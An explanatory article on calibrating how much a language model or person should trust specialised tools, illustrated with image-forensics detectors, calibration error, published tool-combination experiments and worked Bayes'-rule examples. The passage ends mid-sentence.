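# Calibrating trust in specialised tools in AI-assisted decision systems

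## What it means to calibrate trust in a specialised tool

Calibrating trust in a specialised tool means deciding how much weight to give the output of a program that is reliable on some kinds of input and unreliable on others. The problem arises when a language model or a person uses such a program to help decide, for instance, whether a photograph is genuine or a piece of code is safe to run. Calibration is difficult because the program's output often looks the same for both kinds of input.

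Image forensics, the study of whether pictures are authentic, offers an example. In *Dissecting Agentic Forensics*, Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026) ran seven detectors of image manipulation on a genuine landscape photograph of cattle in a pasture. Two of the seven look for altered human faces, such as one person's face pasted over another's. The photograph contains no human faces, yet these two detectors returned scores of 0.83 and 0.95, where anything above 0.5 counts as an alarm. A language model then had to decide how to treat the alarms, and it dismissed both on the ground that a face detector has nothing to analyse in a picture of cows.

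Li and colleagues helped the model do this by giving it a short card for each detector, stating its purpose. Their instructions also cited the score from a face detector applied to a landscape as an example of a meaningless score. Without the cards and the instructions, the model could mistake a score of 0.95 for strong evidence of forgery.

The overseer is the language model or person that consults the tools and makes the decision. A specialised tool is a program or model that answers one kind of question and is reliable only on some inputs. A tool report is what the tool returns for one case, such as a label, a score or a search result. A tool's domain of competence is the set of cases on which its error rate is known and acceptably low.

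Both halves of that last definition matter. A detector may do well on a kind of picture that nobody has tested it on, but an overseer has no grounds for counting on it there. The domain of competence is also distinct from the tool's stated purpose. RADAR, another of the seven detectors, looks for regions repainted with an image generator, and a pasture with cows in it is a proper input. Yet it gave this photograph 1.0, the highest possible score, and marked the whole foreground cow as suspect, although nobody had edited the cow.

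### How a language model consults a tool

A language model produces text and cannot run a program by itself. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, illustrates the usual arrangement with a question about the weather in Paris. The developer's application sends the model the question and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The model replies with a request to use the weather tool with "Paris" as the input. The application runs the tool and sends the output back to the model, which either writes its answer (25 degrees) or requests another tool. The output is typically a string of text, which the model interprets as it does the rest of the conversation.

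The model therefore has very little information about the tool. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it receives the developer's description and the result of the call, but never the code that produced the result. If a call fails outright, the application can flag the error, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains. A wrong answer from a program that ran normally carries no flag. Li and colleagues give an example, RADAR's report on a genuine photograph of three zebras. The report labels the picture as tampered with and lists a score of 1.0, a run time of 0.88 seconds and a status of "ok". The status shows only that the software ran without a fault, not whether anyone had edited the photograph.

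The overseer does not always choose its tools. In the cattle experiment, a fixed program ran all seven detectors on every picture and passed the reports to the language model, which only had to decide what to trust. In other systems, the model also decides whether to call a tool and whether to call it again.

### Accuracy, calibrated scores and trust

"This detector is 95% accurate", "this detector is 95% confident" and "I should believe this detector" are different claims, but people confuse them.

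A tool's average accuracy is the share of cases in a given test that it got right. The same tool can score differently on a test with a different mix of cases.

Calibration, as a property of scores, concerns whether the tool's stated confidence matches its record. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it through a simple expectation: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct, and likewise at every other level of confidence. To measure how far a tool falls short, they sort its predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

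expected calibration error = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 pictures. It gives 600 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 480 are right, and 400 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 240 are right. Accuracy in the first group is 0.8, which is 0.1 below the confidence, and accuracy in the second group equals the confidence. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers, or 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

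A tool can be accurate but poorly calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer neural network with a 110-layer one on the same image-classification task. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the smaller network's confidence was about right. Their explanation is that once a big network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training penalty by becoming more confident, so training pushes its confidence up. A tool can also be well calibrated but useless. A detector that returns 0.5 for every picture in a collection that is half fake is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone tell which pictures are fake.

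The two properties can also be improved by different methods. Temperature scaling, a common correction, rescales a network's raw outputs by a single number fitted on held-out examples. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this changes the network's confidence but not its accuracy.

Many scores have had no such correction. Two of the cards in Li and colleagues' system carry a warning that the detector's score is not a calibrated probability. Li and colleagues also use the word "calibration" for the step that puts all seven detectors on a common scale from 0 to 1. This step makes 0.5 the alarm threshold for each detector, but it does not turn a score of 0.95 into a 95% chance of forgery.

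Even when a tool's confidence scores are properly calibrated, the overseer still doesn't know how far to trust it on a particular case. Suppose a face detector examines 1,000 pictures, 940 portraits and 60 landscapes, and reports whether someone has manipulated each one, always with confidence 0.95.

| Kind of picture | Pictures | Correct reports | Share correct | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
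| Portraits | 940 | 920 | 98% | 95% |
| Landscapes | 60 | 30 | 50% | 95% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 95% |

The detector is 95% accurate on average and reports 95% confidence, so its calibration is perfect and its expected calibration error is zero. But if 30 of the landscapes are edited and 30 are genuine, and the detector raises the alarm on 24 of each, then an alarm is equally likely whether or not a landscape is fake. An overseer who receives one learns nothing about whether the landscape was edited (the likelihood ratio is 1).

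A calibration measure that bins predictions by confidence alone cannot reveal this fault, which appears only when someone sorts the pictures by content. Guo and colleagues also describe a stricter measure, the maximum calibration error, which takes the worst gap in any bin instead of the average. It is also zero here, because all 1,000 predictions sit in the same bin. Guo and colleagues state that the methods for correcting scores assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the cases used for the correction. Correcting a detector's scores on portraits therefore does not guarantee that they will be calibrated on pictures of pastures.

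The overseer, however, can often see what kind of case it has, since telling a landscape from a portrait takes no forensic skill. Calibrated trust means relying on a tool according to how often it is right on the kind of case at hand. In this example, that means relying on the detector slightly more than its average accuracy suggests for portraits and not at all for landscapes.

However, "the kind at hand" can be defined in several ways. The photograph of the cattle is a landscape, a picture of animals, a backlit picture, and a picture from one particular collection, and the detector may have a different error rate on each of these groups. If an overseer chooses a narrower group, it fits the case better but contains fewer tested examples.

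### Trust in automation before language models

Psychologists and engineers studied the same problem in autopilots and factory controllers long before anyone connected a language model to a detector. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed that research and proposed the account that much later work builds on. They define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. The two usually go together, but a pilot may trust an autopilot and have no time to engage it.

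Lee and See distinguish between the calibration and the resolution of trust. Calibration is the overall match between trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. An overseer who believes every tool about 80% of the time, when the tools' true accuracies run from 50% to 99%, has poor resolution, even if 80% is the right average.

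Specificity is the property that matters most for specialised tools. A person with high functional specificity trusts particular functions or modes of a system to different degrees, while someone with low functional specificity trusts the whole system to the same degree. With high temporal specificity, a person's trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. The name "temporal" is a little misleading, because Lee and See also use it for the adjustments a person should make when a change in the situation makes the automation better or worse. An overseer who believes the invented face detector 95% of the time on every picture is well calibrated on average, but goes wrong on landscapes because its trust has no specificity.

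A general disposition to trust is different from calibrated trust. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more suspicious people will be better at catching a tool's failures.

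Lee and See name three bases for well-fitted trust in automation: its performance so far, its process (how it works), and its purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust tends to be robust when it rests on several of these and fragile when it rests on only one. A language model that calls a tool is poorly placed to form robust trust, because the interface hides the process and, unless the developer supplies a track record, the model may have no evidence of performance beyond the current conversation. That leaves purpose, which the model gets from the tool's description. In Li and colleagues' system, this description, the card, was the only information the language models had about each detector in advance.

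In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is overreliance that leads to failures of monitoring or biased decisions, and disuse is neglect or underuse. They used a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a function without regard to the effect on the people who must work with it. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

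Disuse can be a reasonable response to a tool's errors. Parasuraman and Riley found that it commonly results from false alarms, which designers make more likely when they set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same point about cars: because collisions are so rare, most warnings can be false even from a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate. A driver may learn to ignore such a system because most of its warnings are false, and then may crash after ignoring a correct one.

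Any overseer over-relies on a tool when it follows a report even though the available evidence favoured another answer, and under-relies when it sets aside a report that the evidence favoured. Both are judged by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the tool turned out to be right. An overseer that follows a well-tested tool inside its domain of competence, with nothing to suggest an error, has not over-relied if the tool turns out to be wrong. An overseer that accepts a face detector's report that a landscape image was edited has over-relied, even if someone did edit the sky.

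The distinction affects how to interpret experiments on language models. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes tests in which the experimenters corrupted tool outputs and counted how often models adopted the false results. A model that adopts a planted error is overrelying on the tool, in the strict sense, only if it had some reason to doubt the result, from its own knowledge or from the rest of the case.

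Experiments of this kind measure reliance, which is a behaviour, so they do not need to settle whether a language model has attitudes. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) applies the older idea to behaviour by counting a model's reliance on an imperfect partner as calibrated when the model chooses the action with the lowest expected total cost, given the evidence so far and the decisions still to come.

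Believing a report and acting on it are separate steps, and whether to act depends partly on the consequences of an error. Chu and Huang point out that a reliable contribution may still be worth checking if an error would be serious, while checking an unreliable one is of little use if no result could change the decision. An overseer that receives a tool's report therefore has to decide how much the report should change its judgement, as well as whether the tool is good in general. It also needs a way to estimate how reliable the tool is on similar cases, when its own experience is short and the published accuracy is an average over other people's cases. If several tools report, it has to combine their reports while allowing for the possibility that they fail on the same pictures for the same reasons. Finally, it has to decide when a further check is worthwhile and when to escalate, which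 means declining to decide and passing the case to a person or a stronger process.

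## Image forensics, where detectors fail outside their training

A fake picture can differ from a genuine one in several unrelated ways, and most detectors look for only one or two of them.

### The traces that detectors learn

Slight flaws in a camera's sensor add the same faint noise pattern to every photograph it takes, and a region pasted in from elsewhere interrupts that pattern. Saving a picture as a JPEG discards fine detail. If a pasted region has a different compression history from its surroundings, it stands out when a program recompresses the whole picture at several quality settings. Resizing leaves regular patterns that appear as peaks in a picture's frequency spectrum. *Code-in-the-Loop Forensics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model 12 small programs that look for traces like these, and none of them examines what the picture shows.

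Detecting pictures from an image generator requires other methods. One is to have a generator reconstruct the picture and measure the difference between the original and the reconstruction, which tends to be smaller for generated pictures than for photographs. Another is to look for semantic errors, such as malformed hands or shadows that fall the wrong way.

The most useful trace depends on how someone made the fake. In *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 22 forensic programs on forged pictures and their untouched originals. They measured how much better each program's heat map picked out the altered region in the forgery than the same region in the original. Programs that examine compression did best on 75.7% of the pictures in AutoSplice, a collection of spliced JPEGs, but on only 1.2% of those in DocTamper, a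 collection of altered documents. Programs that examine noise did best most often there, on 39.8%.

Tan and colleagues also measured how much consulting the wrong program hurts performance. Their language model reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed fakes and false alarms) of 78.5% when it chose its own programs, 75.1% in a version without any, and 72.6% with randomly chosen programs. An irrelevant heat map was worse than none because the model treated the highlighted areas as evidence.

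Most current detectors are neural networks that learn their traces from examples, so their accuracy also depends on which generators made the examples. In tests by Tan and colleagues, DRCT, a detector that learns from reconstructions, was right on 86.7% of the test pictures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only 32.7% of those for SDXL, a later generator from the same family.

According to *EvoGuard* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one reason for such drops is that a network that learns the fingerprints of particular generators treats everything without those fingerprints as genuine. Such a detector should miss new fakes, and some do. On Bfree-Test, a collection that includes pictures gathered from social networks, a detector called AIDE correctly identified 94.7% of the genuine pictures but only 8.7% of the fakes. FakeVLM had the opposite fault on the same collection, correctly identifying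 96.1% of the fakes but only 41.7% of the genuine pictures. So an overseer that knows a detector is outside its domain of competence still doesn't know whether it will tend to miss fakes or flag genuine pictures.

Commercial detectors have the same trouble. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) describes a test of five of them for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using 15 genuine pictures related to the 2026 Iran war. Three of the five labelled at least one picture as AI-generated, and the worst, ScamAI, labelled six. Hive and Sightengine raised no false alarms, but they were the weakest at catching versions that the journalists had altered heavily with AI (Sightengine caught 5 of 15). The chief executive of ZeroGPT, another of the five, blamed compression, resizing, blur and unusual lighting, and said that news pictures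 from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. Fifteen pictures are too few to rank the products. Still, trying all five would usually not have settled whether a picture was genuine, because their results conflicted on 35 of the 45 genuine and edited pictures.

### Seven detectors, seven auditors and a judge

Li and colleagues built their system to find out which parts of such an arrangement contribute to its performance. It accepts any picture and decides whether someone has manipulated it and how. Besides the two face detectors, it has two detectors for wholly AI-generated pictures and three for local edits, which return a heat map as well as a score. Of these three, RADAR covers regions repainted with a diffusion model (the kind of generator behind Stable Diffusion), NFA-ViT covers repainting with diffusion models and with an older kind of generator, and TruFor covers repainting,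 splicing and areas copied within the same picture.

Triage begins after the detectors have run. For each detector, a separate language model call receives the picture, the detector's card, its score and any heat map. Li and colleagues call this model an auditor. It is instructed to check scope first and to discard the report, however high the score, if the picture lacks the kind of content the detector was built for. If the scope fits, the auditor checks whether the score is far from 0.5 and whether the heat map concentrates on something a forger might plausibly have changed.

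A final call, the judge, receives the reports that survive, the auditors' reasons, the heat maps and the picture. Its prompt prescribes an order of work:

1. Inspect the picture for inconsistent lighting, texture or perspective.
2. List the conflicts between detectors, on the assumption that a picture contains at most one kind of manipulation.
3. Consider whether each alarm might be false, for instance because the score is close to 0.5, the heat map follows natural texture, or no other detector with the same purpose agrees.
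4. Give a verdict of manipulated or authentic, and name the detector that decided it.

The judge cannot abstain.

In the zebra photograph, the auditors discarded both face detectors and kept RADAR's score of 1.0. The judge, GPT-5, then rejected RADAR's alarm on the grounds that its heat map followed the zebras' stripes, TruFor's weak alarm pointed mostly to a different animal, and NFA-ViT had found nothing. In a third case, a portrait with a swapped face, the two face detectors returned 0.98 and 1.00, and the judge correctly relied on them. The same detectors had returned 0.83 and 0.95 for the cattle, so the scores alone would hardly have distinguished the two images.

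Li and colleagues tested six versions on two sets of pictures. The familiar set has 135 manipulated and 105 genuine pictures from the benchmarks on which developers first evaluated the detectors. The unfamiliar set has 100 of each, from collections outside every detector's training and evaluation data. Gemma in the table is Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google. The last column gives the share of manipulated pictures that the system flagged as manipulated while crediting a detector suited to that manipulation.

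| Version | Genuine cleared, familiar | Fakes caught, familiar | Genuine cleared, unfamiliar | Fakes caught, unfamiliar | Suitable detector credited, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no language model | 9.5% | 100% | 7% | 100% | 61% |
| One Gemma call does everything | 49.5% | 98.5% | 37% | 96% | 70% |
| Auditors and judge, shorter judge prompt (Gemma) | 50.5% | 99.3% | 39% | 98% | 77% |
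| Full system, GPT-4o | 31.4% | 97.8% | 28% | 99% | 63% |
| Full system, Gemma | 61.0% | 97.0% | 47% | 95% | 74% |
| Full system, Gemma auditors, GPT-5 judge | 86.7% | 90.4% | 82% | 86% | 72% |

Nearly all the variation between detectors is on genuine pictures. On the unfamiliar set, they catch 86% to 100% of fakes but clear 7% to 82% of genuine pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is knowing when to trust a detector, and that detecting manipulation is comparatively easy.

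The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The fixed rule declares a picture manipulated if any of the seven detectors scores above 0.5, so each detector adds to the false alarms. If each one independently flagged 32% of genuine pictures, at least one would flag 93% of them (1 − 0.68⁷ ≈ 0.93), which matches the rate in the table. A pool that flags 93% of genuine pictures will also flag nearly every fake, whether or not any detector has found the forgery. For 39 of the 100 unfamiliar fakes, the detector credited with the detection was built for another kind of manipulation, so the verdict was right by accident.

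The separate parts bring modest gains. Restoring the steps on conflicts and false alarms to the judge's prompt raised the share of genuine pictures cleared from 39% to 47% on the unfamiliar set and from 50.5% to 61% on the familiar one. The 8-point gain on the unfamiliar set could be partly due to chance, and Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the share rose on both sets.

The value of separate auditors is less certain. Li and colleagues estimate it at about 10 points by comparing the single Gemma call with the full system. But according to their list of versions, the single call lacked the judge's guidance as well as the auditors, whereas the prompt in their supplement does include the step on conflicts. If the list is right, the single call should instead be compared with the version that has auditors and the shorter prompt, and the auditors added only one or two points.

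Replacing Gemma with GPT-5 as the judge made a much larger difference. The system cleared 35 more of the 100 unfamiliar genuine pictures but missed nine more fakes. When GPT-5 flagged a fake, it credited a suitable detector 84% of the time (72 of 86), compared with 78% for Gemma (74 of 95).

Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to better reasoning about which evidence to trust. But the judge also receives the picture, and GPT-5 may simply be better at recognising a genuine photograph. Having GPT-5 judge the pictures without any detectors would have distinguished between the two explanations, but none of the six versions does this.

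Some false alarms also come from detectors working within their purpose. RADAR's alarms on the zebras and the cow were of this kind, so checking its scope could not have removed them. The auditors also judged whether the heat maps looked plausible, but they did so inconsistently in these examples. The auditor called RADAR's map coherent and kept the report when the map covered the whole foreground cow, but called the map uninformative and discarded the report when it covered almost the whole person in the swapped-face portrait. Each decision either fit the correct verdict or did no harm, but a description of the detector's purpose can't justify treating the two maps differently. To do that, the auditors would need a record of how often RADAR is wrong on pictures with one large, prominent subject.

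### How AgentFoX gives a language model the detectors' records

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) supply such records in *AgentFoX*. Their system addresses a narrower question, whether a picture is AI-generated, with four detectors. These use reconstruction residue (DRCT), frequency artefacts (SPAI), semantic inconsistencies (RINE) and patterns within small patches (PatchShuffle). When Yu and colleagues ran all four on samples from seven public datasets, their results differed on 43.1% of the pictures. AgentFoX runs all four detectors and weighs their reports, whereas some systems, such as UniShield, have a language model select a suitable detector.

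Most of the work happens before any new picture arrives. Yu and colleagues take a reference collection of pictures whose origin they know, drawn from a dataset called GenImage, and divide it into a training part and a validation part. The system then rescales each detector's scores. It fits five candidate mappings on the training part, each of which converts a raw score into a probability. Temperature scaling is one of them. Another, histogram binning, sorts the scores into bins and replaces each score with the proportion of fakes in its bin. For each detector, the system keeps the mapping with the lowest expected calibration error on the validation part:

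chosen mapping = the candidate ψ that minimises ECE(ψ(detector's score)) on the validation pictures

It also records each detector's accuracy and calibration before and after rescaling, along with a description of how the detector works.

Next, the system groups the reference pictures by similarity, separately for three kinds of features. CLIP features describe what a picture shows, SRM features describe the fine noise left after a filter removes the content, and CFA features describe traces of the colour filter over a camera's sensor. For each kind, the k-means algorithm sorts the training pictures into clusters, and the system assigns each validation picture to the cluster with the nearest centre. It then records each detector's accuracy within each cluster, how many validation pictures the cluster holds, and how compact it is.

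When a new picture arrives, GPT-4o describes anything visually odd about it and the four detectors score it. The system then rescales the scores and finds the nearest cluster in each space. It writes all of this as text, including which detectors did well on similar pictures. A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the text, resolves the disagreements and writes a report, which it checks against the evidence. The process takes about 27 seconds and 25,600 tokens (word fragments) per picture, while the detectors alone need less than two seconds.

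The records made a large difference on X-Fuse, a test that Yu and colleagues built from pictures on which the four detectors conflict. The system was right on 67.4% of the pictures without any records, 68.4% with the overall averages in the general records, 73.8% with the cluster records for similar pictures, and 79.8% with both.

The overseer's ability mattered, as it did in Li and colleagues' tests. When Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, read the same kinds of records, accuracy was 60.5%.

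### Why fixed rules for combining detectors fail

The obvious alternative to a language model is a fixed rule. Yu and colleagues tested a majority vote of the four detectors and GPT-4o, an average of the detectors' probabilities, and three small neural networks they had trained on GenImage to combine the evidence. The table gives accuracy on five sets of pictures. The last three sets come from RRDataset, which contains pictures in their original form, after physical recapture (such as photographing a screen), and after transmission through social media. The best-detector row names the detector that did best on each set, and the trained-network row is for the network with the highest overall accuracy.

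| Method | WIRA | WildFake | RRDataset, original | RRDataset, recaptured | RRDataset, social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 95.5% (PatchShuffle) | 78.9% (SPAI) | 85.8% (PatchShuffle) | 58.4% (RINE) | 66.3% (RINE) |
| Majority vote | 90.6% | 62.5% | 76.4% | 48.0% | 50.7% |
| Average of probabilities | 95.7% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 55.4% | 60.9% |
| Trained network | 87.6% | 66.4% | 77.5% | 51.8% | 50.5% |
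| GPT-4o alone | 52.7% | 90.9% | 90.1% | 68.8% | 79.2% |
| AgentFoX | 95.8% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 64.9% | 73.2% |

Recapture and social media reduced the majority vote and the trained network to roughly the accuracy of a coin toss. On the social-media set, the three networks had accuracies of 50% to 50.5%. Yu and colleagues also report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the genuine and fake classes, which was about 0.35 for these networks. If half the pictures in a set are fake, a program that gives every picture the same label has an accuracy of 50% and a macro-F1 of 0.33, so the networks must have been giving almost every picture the same label.

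Degradation explains only part of these results, because voting and the trained network already did worse than the best single detector on all three undegraded sets. Only averaging the probabilities went from slightly better than the best detector on the undegraded pictures to worse on the degraded ones. The comparison is also hard on fixed rules, since an overseer would not know in advance which detector would be best. Over all the pictures together, averaging was right 70.0% of the time and the best single detector 67.6%.

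Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to a change in which traces are most reliable. Compression and recapture destroy fine detail in the pixels, while errors in what the picture shows survive. The detectors' results support this. PatchShuffle was the best of the four on RRDataset's original pictures, at 85.8%, but fell to 50.1% on pictures that had passed through social media. RINE fell only from 77.3% to 66.3% and became the best. A network that learned its weights on clean pictures still gives more weight to detectors that no longer work. The training data may have made this worse, because PatchShuffle was also trained on part of GenImage and probably looked more reliable there than it is elsewhere.

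But a shift in the best trace cannot fully explain the majority vote's poor accuracy, because the vote has no learned weights to go out of date. On the social-media pictures, the four detectors were right 50.1%, 58.1%, 62.7% and 66.3% of the time, and GPT-4o alone was right 79.2% of the time. If all five had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right on about 74% of the pictures, but it was right on only 50.7%. A majority vote does that much worse than most of its members when several of them are wrong on the same pictures, which would happen if compression pushed most of the detectors towards the same answer.

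Zhu and colleagues' experiment shows a simpler way for a fixed rule to fail, which is by letting weaker detectors drag down a strong one. They combined a detector called MIRROR with three much weaker ones. Averaged over three test collections, MIRROR alone had a balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on genuine pictures and on fakes) of 92.0%. Combining all four lowered this to 91.1% with a weighted vote, 89.6% with an average of confidences, and 87.3% with a trained network that weights the detectors.

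When Zhu and colleagues calibrated the scores before combining them, the weighted vote dropped to 84.3% and the average to 82.5%. AgentFoX may have the same problem, because it chooses its mappings by their calibration error on GenImage and applies them to pictures from elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues describe each detector's strengths to their own language model in loose words instead of exact figures because, they argue, the figures will not hold for new pictures.

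### Where AgentFoX falls short

AgentFoX's strongest result is avoiding the collapse in accuracy seen with GPT-4o alone on the WIRA pictures, where GPT-4o was right on only 52.7% and AgentFoX on 95.8%. But on the recaptured and social-media pictures, GPT-4o alone beat AgentFoX by about four and six points. If the language model had fully accounted for the loss of the traces the detectors rely on, it would have given more weight to GPT-4o's description, and the gap would have been smaller. Over all five sets, AgentFoX led GPT-4o by two points, 78.4% to 76.4%.

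Yu and colleagues built X-Fuse from pictures in six datasets. They sorted the pictures by which of the four detectors were right, which gives 16 possible patterns, and drew from each group under a fixed quota so that easy pictures, on which most detectors are right, would not dominate. As a result, each detector alone is right about half the time, so a method can beat any one of them without being very accurate. The trained networks, which did so badly on degraded pictures, reached about 69% on X-Fuse, while FakeVLM reached 75.6% and AgentFoX 79.8%.

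AgentFoX's lead does not hold across all six datasets. On the pictures from AIGCDetect, it was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 88.1% for FakeVLM and more than 81% for each of the three trained networks. FakeVLM also did better on Community Forensics, 94.0% to 88.0%, although Yu and colleagues' table shows AgentFoX's result in bold as the best.

The system is also sensitive to the form of the reports it receives. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with FakeVLM as the source of the visual description, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 76.2%, even though FakeVLM is more accurate on its own. They attribute the drop to FakeVLM's tendency to state a verdict, whereas GPT-4o describes what looks odd without drawing a conclusion. If they are right, the language model gave too much weight to FakeVLM's reports because they were phrased as verdicts.

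AgentFoX's records give each detector's accuracy only on pictures from GenImage, and a picture that someone has photographed off a screen may resemble none of these. The system still assigns every new picture to the nearest cluster, however distant, and passes that cluster's record to the language model. The accompanying quality notes describe how compact and well populated the cluster is, but not how far the new picture lies from it. The language model can therefore receive a detailed but irrelevant record for a picture unlike anything in the reference collection. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on how representative the reference data are. The genuine pictures that it wrongly called fake include screenshots, very blurred photographs and pictures with digital watermarks.

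## How much a tool's report should change a judgement

AgentFoX gives its language model each detector's accuracy on similar pictures. How far an alarm should change the model's judgement depends on how much more often the detector flags fakes than genuine pictures. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, because it lumps missed fakes together with false alarms and varies with the share of fakes in the test. How much more often the detector flags fakes depends in turn on whether it can handle that kind of picture, which the overseer often doesn't know.

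### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose a detector flags 95% of fakes and 5% of genuine pictures within its domain of competence. It is then 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine picture, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 19.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives, is simplest when written in odds. The odds that a picture is fake are the probability that it is fake divided by the probability that it is genuine, and the rule is a multiplication:

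odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose 10% of the pictures that reach the overseer are fake. The odds that a picture is fake are 1 to 9 before the report, and an alarm raises them to 19 to 9, which is a probability of 19 ÷ 28, or 68%. Counting pictures gives the same answer. Of 1,000 pictures, 100 are fake and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 genuine ones, so 95 of its 140 alarms, or 68%, are correct.

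The 10% is the base rate, the share of fakes among pictures like this one. An overseer that has already looked at the picture can instead start from its own estimate of the probability that the picture is fake.

A clean result also has a likelihood ratio, here 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 1/19. It would lower the probability of a fake from 10% to 0.6%.

Working out the ratios for alarms and clean results separately can change how an overseer should read a detector. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, AIDE missed most fakes (it flagged 8.7% of them and 5.3% of genuine pictures), while FakeVLM flagged most pictures of both kinds (96.1% of fakes and 58.3% of genuine pictures). An alarm from either detector is only about 1.6 times as probable for a fake as for a genuine picture, so it should barely change the overseer's mind. A clean result from FakeVLM is about 11 times as probable for a genuine picture as for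 a fake, whereas one from AIDE is almost equally probable for both.

### When the picture may lie outside the domain

Suppose that outside its domain the invented detector flags 40% of fakes and 40% of genuine pictures, so an alarm there has a ratio of 1. The overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that its picture lies inside the domain. To weigh an alarm, it needs the overall probability of an alarm for a fake and for a genuine picture, allowing for both possibilities each time:

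probability of an alarm if fake = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.675

probability of an alarm if genuine = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.225

likelihood ratio = 0.675 ÷ 0.225 = 3

If 10% of pictures are fake, the alarm raises the odds that a picture is fake from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. An overseer that ignores domain estimates the probability at 68%.

A tempting shortcut is to average the two ratios, 19 and 1, and use 10. This would give a probability of 53%, which is far too high. The reason is clear from a count of 2,000 pictures, half of them inside the domain:

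| | Fakes | Fakes flagged | Genuine pictures | Genuine pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | 100 | 95 | 900 | 45 |
| Outside the domain | 100 | 40 | 900 | 360 |
| All | 200 | 135 | 1,800 | 405 |

Of the 405 false alarms, 360 come from outside the domain. The correct ratio is the average of 19 and 1, weighted by the number of false alarms inside and outside the domain: (45 × 19 + 360 × 1) ÷ 405 = 3. The simple average would be right only if the detector flagged genuine pictures equally often in both.

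In general, let d be the chance that the picture is inside the domain, s the share of fakes that the detector flags there, f the share of genuine pictures that it flags there, and a the share of pictures of either kind that it flags outside. Then

likelihood ratio of an alarm = [d × s + (1 − d) × a] ÷ [d × f + (1 − d) × a]

Small doubts about whether the picture is inside the detector's domain have large effects. The ratio drops from 17.7 when the overseer is 99% sure that the picture is inside to 10.5 when it is 90% sure. A better detector hardly helps an overseer that remains unsure. Even if the detector never made a mistake inside its domain, a 50% chance that the picture is outside would limit the ratio to 3.5 and the probability of a fake to 28%.

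The formula also shows that an overseer needs to know how often the detector raises alarms outside its domain, not just that those alarms are worthless. If it flagged only 1% of pictures there, the ratio would be 16, because nearly every alarm on a genuine picture would come from inside the domain. If it flagged 95%, the ratio would be 1.9. AIDE and FakeVLM differ in this way in practice. If the invented detector behaved like AIDE outside its domain, the ratio would be about 10, and if it behaved like FakeVLM, about 3, even though alarms from those two detectors are equally weak on their own.

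Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, developed a model of this kind for scientific measurement. Their instrument is either fully reliable and always reports correctly whether some consequence of a hypothesis holds, or it is a randomiser that gives a positive report with a fixed probability whatever the truth. The invented detector fits this model if 95% of fakes and 5% of genuine pictures carry a certain trace, which the detector always recognises inside its domain. Outside its domain, it raises the alarm at random 40% of the time, whether or not the trace is present.

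Li and colleagues' auditors classify an input as either inside or outside a tool's domain. This works for a face detector on the cattle photograph, which has a close to zero chance of being inside the detector's domain. But a yes-or-no check cannot express a chance of 50% or 90%, and the ratio in the example rises from 3 to 10.5 between those two values.

### What the alarm reveals about the detector

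An alarm should change the overseer's opinion of the detector, as the same count of 2,000 pictures shows. Half of the pictures are inside the detector's domain, so before the report, the chance that a picture is inside is 50%. Only 140 of the 540 pictures that the detector flags are inside, so an alarm lowers that chance to 26%. The chance falls because, at this base rate, the detector flags 14% of pictures inside its domain and 40% of those outside.

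The overseer's final 25% is a blend of what it would believe in each situation. It would put the probability of a fake at 68% if it knew that the picture was inside the domain and at 10% if it knew that the picture was outside:

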